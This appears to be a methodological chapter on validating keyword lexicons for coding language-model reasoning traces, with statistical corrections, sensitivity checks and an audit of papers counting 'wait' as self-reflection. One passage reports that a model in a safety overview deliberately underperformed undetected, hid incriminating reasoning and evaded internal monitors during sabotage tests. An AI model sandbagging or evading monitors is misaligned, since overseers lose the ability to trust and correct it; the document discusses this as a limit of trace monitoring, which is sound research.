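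Suppose the lexicon flags ten similar traces, and the statistical model predicts a 0.7 chance of endorsement for each. Readers code one of them, selected with a probability of 0.1, and find no endorsement. That trace scores 0.7 + (0 − 0.7) / 0.1 = −6.3, and the other nine score 0.7 each. The ten scores average zero, which matches the readers' finding for the one trace that represents all ten. A score of −6.3 isn't useful for judging a single trace, so the method suits averages and regressions rather than decisions about individual texts.

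The selection probabilities can differ, as long as every trace has some chance of being selected. Readers can code half of the flagged traces and an eighth of the unflagged ones, as in the earlier check. The method also handles differential error, because it doesn't assume the lexicon is equally accurate for each model.

Egami and colleagues simulated a regression using automatic codes that were 90% accurate. Without correction, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common various categories were in real texts, using a language model's codes and 100 human labels. For misinformation, the language model was 77.6% accurate and its raw rate was off by 9 points. The corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. For toxicity, the language model was only 56.6% accurate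 and the typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone, so the automatic codes contributed almost nothing.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues used both methods to regress the soundness of their reasoning steps on each step's type, position, length and difficulty. With 200 human labels, design-based supervised learning had about a seventh of the error of the human labels alone and also did better than prediction-powered inference. Its advantage disappeared at about 1,200 labels. Steps from the same problem tend to share errors, and with 1,000 labels, allowing for this made the standard errors 3 to 3.5 times as large. Traces that answer the same question also tend to share errors, so the z of 3.4 in the two-model example would be too high if each model had answered 100 questions ten times.

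Both methods treat the human labels as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the approach to studies in which two readers code a sample and an expert settles some of the cases. In the paper's tests, adding the readers' labels to the expert's reduced the typical error by 10% to 17%. The expert has to review a random sample of the cases on which the readers agree, because two readers can make the same mistake.

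### Sensitivity checks

Human labels measure the accuracy of one version of the lexicon, while a sensitivity check shows how much the result depends on the choices made in building it. The researcher removes one expression at a time, switches off the negation guard, changes how many words the guard searches, and recalculates the result after each change. These invented figures continue the example of Model X and Model Y.

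| Version of the lexicon | Model X | Model Y | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As frozen, with a five-word guard | 22.0% | 16.0% | 6.0 |
| Without "go with the professor" | 8.5% | 9.0% | −0.5 |
| Without "trust the professor" | 19.0% | 12.5% | 6.5 |
| Guard switched off | 26.0% | 19.5% | 6.5 |
| Three-word guard | 22.5% | 16.5% | 6.0 |
| Ten-word guard | 20.5% | 15.0% | 5.5 |

The guard changes each model's rate by several points but hardly affects the gap between them. The gap depends entirely on "go with the professor". It could still be real, since a real difference could show up mainly in one common phrase, but the researcher should check Model Y's unflagged traces for endorsements worded differently.

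Removing expressions one at a time can understate how much a result depends on them if several expressions match the same traces. For example, after "go with the professor" is removed, "I'll go with the professor's answer" may still match a pattern for "the professor's answer". Removing related expressions together avoids this. Stable results aren't evidence of accuracy, because every version of the lexicon may miss the same endorsements.

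The researcher can also try different error rates. When there are no labels to measure these rates, Edwards and colleagues suggest applying the Rogan-Gladen correction over a range of plausible values and excluding combinations that give an impossible result. Suppose specificity is 95% for both models and recall is 90% for Model X. If Model Y's recall is 60%, the gap between the models disappears. If Model Y's recall is 75%, the corrected rates are 20% for Model X and 15.7% for Model Y, leaving a gap of 4.3 points. The finding therefore depends on whether Model Y's recall could plausibly be as low as 60%, which readers can test.

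These checks should be part of the plan that the researcher freezes with the lexicon, and the paper should report all of them.

### Matching the claim to the validation

| Claim | Example | Validation it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency of a phrase | "Go with the professor" appears in 13% of traces | tests that the pattern works, a stated unit and denominator, and a check for text copied from the prompt |
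| Rate of endorsement | 20% of traces endorse the hint | a written definition, blind human labels on held-out traces, and a corrected rate whose interval includes the uncertainty in those labels |
| Difference between models | Model X endorses the hint more often than Model Y | the same validation for each model separately, with allowance for trace length |
| Reason for an answer | The model chose B because of the professor | repeated runs with and without the hint, to compare how often the answer changes |

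Text coding can't support the last claim, because a trace may omit what influenced the answer. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer in 1,000 runs, and perfectly accurate readers find that 300 of the traces endorse the hint. If the model rarely changes its answer without a hint, most of the other 700 switches probably depended on the hint too. The corrections in this section can't account for those switches, because they only bring the lexicon's rate closer to the readers' 30%.

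How much a trace discloses can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it deliberately underperformed without being detected, and it sometimes evades OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show how often it would do so in ordinary use.

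OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. If a lexicon found fewer admissions of rule-breaking in Astra's traces, the cause could therefore be better behavior, less disclosure or both. Telling these apart requires evidence from outside the trace, such as a record of the commands the model ran. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond examining a model's reasoning.

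## A worked audit: counting words such as "wait" as self-reflection

A reasoning model working on a mathematics problem may write "Wait, that can't be right" and go back over its last step. Researchers call this self-reflection, and several groups measure it by searching for words such as "wait" and "recheck".

*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models reflect before they are trained as reasoning models. It compares Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model, with a version fine-tuned on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for reflection in a wider range of pretrained models. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports training two reasoning models to reflect less. All three papers use mathematics problems, but their lexicons share only one expression,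 "think again".

| | Zhu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expressions | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| "Wait" | included | left out because of false matches | included |
| Other entries | "recheck", "reconsider", "try again" | "recheck", "double-check", "go over the steps" | "but", "however", "check", "hmm" |
| Score | any match in a response | any match, combined with an LLM judge | number of matches |

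### Defining reflection

Zhu and colleagues describe self-reflection as a model's ability to revisit, evaluate and revise its own reasoning, but they count any response that contains one of their listed words as self-reflection. Under that rule, no match can be a false positive. A model that writes "Wait, is that right? Yes" has revisited a step without revising anything, and coders would need a written definition to decide whether that counts.

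The gap matters most for the pretrained model, which was coded as reflecting in about 0.6% of responses, or roughly three of the 500 problems. In the example that Zhu and colleagues print, the matching word is in the heading of step 8, "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences". They omit the text under the heading, so readers can't tell whether the model changed its reasoning or only named the next step. If this is a false match, removing it lowers the rate by about a third.

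Liu and colleagues come closer to a usable definition in their judge's instructions, where they mention revisiting the solution, questioning assumptions and considering alternative approaches. Yu and colleagues call the listed words "reflection tokens" and count them directly, without defining the behavior separately.

### What a share of 97.2% measures

In the fine-tuned model's responses, "wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the reflections that Zhu and colleagues detected. They conclude that its high frequency makes it a reliable indicator of reflection.

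Suppose the lexicon makes 1,000 detections, 972 of them from "wait", and 80% of the other 28 are correct. If 95% of the "wait" matches are real reflections, the lexicon's precision is about 95%. If only half are, its precision is about 51%. "Wait" supplies 97.2% of the detections in both cases, because that share is calculated only from the number of matches. It doesn't depend on whether the matches are real reflections or on how many reflections the lexicon misses.

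The figure shows that a hand-check should begin with "wait", because the other 16 expressions together can change the lexicon's precision by at most 2.8 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues report no hand-check of the word. It has ordinary uses in mathematics problems, such as "how long does she wait for the bus?", and a search without word boundaries would also find it in "waiter" and "await".

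Liu and colleagues left out "wait" and "try again" because both often produced false matches. Removing them from Zhu and colleagues' lexicon would eliminate at least 97.2% of its detections. Both groups could be right about their own texts. Pretrained models often drift off topic, so "wait" may be a poor sign of reflection in their responses but a good one in a reasoning model's. If so, we can't assume the word works equally well on the two models that Zhu and colleagues compare.

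Leaving out "wait" can also make the count miss reflection. To show that the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base reflects, Liu and colleagues print a response that includes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." This looks like genuine reflection, but its only obvious markers are the two expressions they excluded.

### Where the expressions came from

Zhu and colleagues say earlier analyses informed their list. They cite the DeepSeek-R1 report and Oat, a software framework for training language models, but give no source for individual expressions. They don't describe choosing the words from their own test responses, which would be a form of circularity.

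Their list may still suit one model better than the other. The fine-tuned model learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, in which "wait" is common, while Zhu and colleagues note that the pretrained model marks reflection with somewhat different words. The list matched nearly 100% of the fine-tuned model's responses and 0.6% of the pretrained model's. Uneven recall is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could make the 0.6% much too low. If the list matches only one in ten of the pretrained model's reflections, the true rate is 6%. A higher rate would strengthen the claim that reflection begins before fine-tuning and weaken the claim that it is extremely rare at that stage.

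A follow-up experiment depends more heavily on the list. Zhu and colleagues gave the pretrained model the fine-tuned model's reasoning up to the point where the fine-tuned model reflected, then let the pretrained model continue. It now reflected in 18.6% of cases, which they interpret as a hidden capacity for reflection. But a pretrained model tends to continue a text in the same style, and "wait" is a likely next word in this style. Someone would have to read what the model wrote after "wait" to see whether it checked or changed anything, or only imitated the style.

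Yu and colleagues took their words from the outputs of two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's responses. They used a language model to identify reflection words in the outputs, then analysed how frequent those words were. They later trained the same two models to use these words less and reported that the count fell. To defend the list, they compared it with the most frequent reflection words in three other models.

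| Model | Frequent words | On the list | Missing from the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 10 | 9 | "maybe" |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9 | 8 | "maybe" |
| Fin-R1-7B | 8 | 6 | "maybe", "perhaps" |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the list captures universal reflection behaviors. The overlap partly answers the objection, since it shows that the words aren't peculiar to the two models that supplied them. However, the list omits "maybe", which is frequent in all three of the other models.

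However, agreement among the three lists doesn't show that the words indicate reflection. "But" is on all three, and it would also be common in newspaper articles and cookbooks. If the language model mislabels "but" as a reflection word in one set of outputs, it will probably do so in the next, and the lists will agree because they share the error. A better test would be to count the words in texts with little reflection, such as textbook solutions, or to have readers code new traces without seeing the matches.

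The data used for tuning and testing also overlap. The training method treats a problem as easy if a response contains up to 40 listed words, moderate if it contains 41 to 80, and hard if it contains more. Yu and colleagues chose those limits from average counts on the same five benchmarks they used for their final evaluation.

### Context, negation and a count that training lowers

None of the three groups describes a negation guard, so "there's no need to recheck" would match a lexicon that contains "recheck". In Yu and colleagues' counts, ordinary uses of common words are probably a bigger problem than negation. They print an excerpt from the original 7-billion-parameter model's response to a problem about rewriting an infinite sum. It includes "But I don't think I need the numerical value here" and later uses "But I know that" to introduce the next step of the derivation. Both passages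 contain a listed word, although the model isn't reconsidering anything in either.

The trained model's response includes "Wait, is that right? Let me check", which is one thought but contains two listed words. "Double-check" could also count twice because "check" is a separate entry, unless the software counts only the longest match.

By the group's count, the original response has 115 reflection words in 9,713 tokens and the trained model's has 8 in 1,479. The count falls by 93%, but the rate per thousand tokens falls by 54%, from 11.8 to 5.4. Much of the drop in the count therefore comes from the response being shorter.

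There is a more serious problem with using the count as a result, because the training penalised it directly. The reward for each response was

reward = correct × (1 − α₁ × word penalty − α₂ × length penalty)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both penalties lie between 0 and 1 and rise when a response has more listed words, or more tokens, than the model's correct responses usually do. The weight α₁ is 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15, depending on the number of listed words, and the two weights add up to 0.2.

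A model can earn a higher reward by reflecting less or by replacing "wait" with "let me see". Either change would lower the count. Training may therefore have lowered the lexicon's recall, so that it misses a larger share of the reflection in the trained model than in the original (a differential error). Only human readers, or a coder that doesn't depend on the penalised words, could show how much reflection the training removed.

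The practical results don't have this weakness, because Yu and colleagues measured length in tokens and checked the answers. The smaller model's responses became 53.1% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points. The larger model's responses became 35.0% shorter, and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points. When the smaller model was trained without the word penalty, its accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, so discouraging these words seems to help, whether or not they indicate reflection. The evidence is stronger for a claim about shorter, more accurate answers than for one about unnecessary reflection.

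### Combining keywords with a judge

Of the three groups, only Liu and colleagues used a second coder. They collected 40,000 responses for their keyword counts, eight to each of 500 questions at each of ten temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is). They also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether responses contained reflection, partly to find reflection that used none of the listed keywords.

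They publish one false positive from each method. While searching for a suitable multiple of 23, a model writes that if a value of *k* fails, it will "increase *k* and check again". The keywords flag this, although the model is describing a procedure. In the judge's false positive, a model looks for the largest number below 500 that is a multiple of both 3 and 4. It tries 496, finds that 3 doesn't divide it, and moves on to 492. The judge labelled this routine search as reflection, but no keyword matched.

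Liu and colleagues cross-checked the two methods to remove both kinds of error, which appears to mean that they counted a response only if both methods flagged it. Suppose the keywords flag 60% of reflective responses and 5% of the others, while the judge flags 80% and 10%. If their errors are independent, requiring both reduces the false positive rate to 0.5%, but recall falls to 48%. Requiring both also discards the reflections without keywords that the judge was supposed to add.

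Reducing false positives is especially useful here because Liu and colleagues counted a question as reflective if any of its eight responses was. With a false positive rate of 5% per response, a question with no real reflection would have a 34% chance of being counted. At 0.5%, the chance would be about 4%.

The keyword search and the judge are unlikely to make fully independent errors, though. The judge's prompt lists the same 15 keywords as examples of explicit reflection and includes an instruction to report reflection if any form of it is present. This makes the judge more likely to accept a phrase such as "check again" for the same reason the keyword search does. Defining reflection in the prompt without listing the keywords would make the judge a more independent check. Liu and colleagues report no human labels, so the precision and recall of the combined method are unknown.

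Liu and colleagues also tested whether answers are correct more often when the model reflects. They used DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples. They selected questions on which it had reflected in at least one of eight attempts and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of these questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate than the others. They conclude that reflection doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy when the model answers a question, though it might still help during training.

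Comparing responses to the same question is a good design because reflection might otherwise look harmful just by being more common on hard questions. But coding errors tend to shrink real differences, and the groups can be small. If only five of 100 responses contain reflection, one more correct answer among those five raises their accuracy by 20 points. The result supports the cautious conclusion, but it can't show that reflection has no effect.

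### Requiring a change of plan

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, use a stricter code. They count a reasoning shift only if the trace contains an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "hold on", and the model then makes a material change. It has to reject an earlier idea, switch to another method or candidate answer, or resolve a contradiction. "Wait, is that right? Yes" contains a cue but no shift.

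Their software first searches each trace for cues. It codes traces without a cue as "no shift" and passes the rest to GPT-4o, whose unclear or invalid judgments also count as "no shift". On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human labellers with a kappa of 0.79. Its judgments are a much better basis for the code than word frequency. However, the cue search limits recall. If it finds 80% of traces with a real change and GPT-4o recognises 90% of those, the pipeline finds 72%. The researchers acknowledge that it misses changes that aren't stated in the trace.

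They studied more than a million traces from models they were training on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. Overall, 6.31% of traces contained a shift. The most detailed results come from Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Task | Traces | With a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
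| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 723,200 | 7.6% | 2.57% | 16.44% |

Shifts look very harmful in the last row mostly because it combines the tasks. About 83% of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. Even if shifts made no difference within any task, traces with a shift would be right only about 5.2% of the time. The mix of tasks therefore accounts for roughly 11 of the 14 percentage points between traces with and without a shift.

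The mathematics results are more informative. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, the gap fell from 18.4 points to 8.3, which was still highly significant. In crosswords, traces with a shift were right more often, but the same comparison found no significant difference. Their conclusion that shifts seldom improve accuracy is therefore supported mainly for mathematics. The results don't establish that shifting causes mistakes, because a model may change its plan when an attempt is already going badly.

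They also define an "Aha!" moment, which must meet three conditions. Earlier saved versions of the model must have failed the problem, those versions must rarely have shifted on it, and traces with a shift must now be correct more often than traces overall. For each condition, they chose the threshold that best matched human labels on data kept apart from the main results.

All three thresholds were 0.125. With eight attempts per problem, a success rate below 0.125 means no successes. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts, but only about a 1.5% chance of failing all eight at each of five successive versions. "Aha!" moments appeared in 1.79% of samples, partly because the definition is strict. The researchers tried other thresholds and still found very few.

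The crossword prompt told the model to begin its next attempt with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check failed. A simple search for "wait" would count following that instruction as reflection. Counting "wait" only when it comes with a material change protects against this, although the instruction may also have caused some of the changes.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used similar wording to test whether prompting a model to reconsider improves its answers. They asked each question again with the cue added, and accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It rose by only 0.45 points in crosswords and hardly changed in Rush Hour. Counting shifts in the second responses would be circular, because the researchers had supplied the cue. The accuracy gain doesn't have this problem, since it comes from comparing answers with an answer key and doesn't involve the shift detector.

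### A reporting form for lexicons

The form below records what others need to judge or reuse a lexicon. The right-hand column shows the entries for Zhu and colleagues. Many are blank, but readers could fill in several by coding a sample of "wait" matches and unflagged responses from each model.

| Item | What to report | Zhu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | definition, with borderline examples | responses containing words that signal reconsideration or revision; no borderline examples |
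| Unit and score | what receives the code, how matches become a score, and the denominator | whole response; any match; 500 mathematics problems |
| Version | full list, version number and date frozen | all 17 expressions; no version number or freezing date |
| Origin | source of each expression | two earlier works cited for the whole list |
| Matching | word boundaries, capitals, word forms and overlaps | some spelling variants listed; other rules not reported |
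| Data split | texts used to build, adjust and test the lexicon | not reported for the lexicon; 10% of the data used to tune a separate experiment |
| Guard | treatment of negation, questions, quotations and prompt text | not reported |
| Precision | matches read and share correct, for each expression and model | not reported; "wait" supplies 97.2% of detections in one model |
| Recall | unflagged texts read and codes found, for each model | not reported |
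| Human readers | number, what they could see, and agreement before discussion | not reported |
| Second coder | method, prompt and all four counts of agreement and disagreement | not reported |
| Sensitivity | results without each main expression and with other rules | not reported for the lexicon |
| Claim | the strongest claim these checks support | the listed words appear in about 0.6% of the pretrained model's responses and almost all of the fine-tuned model's |
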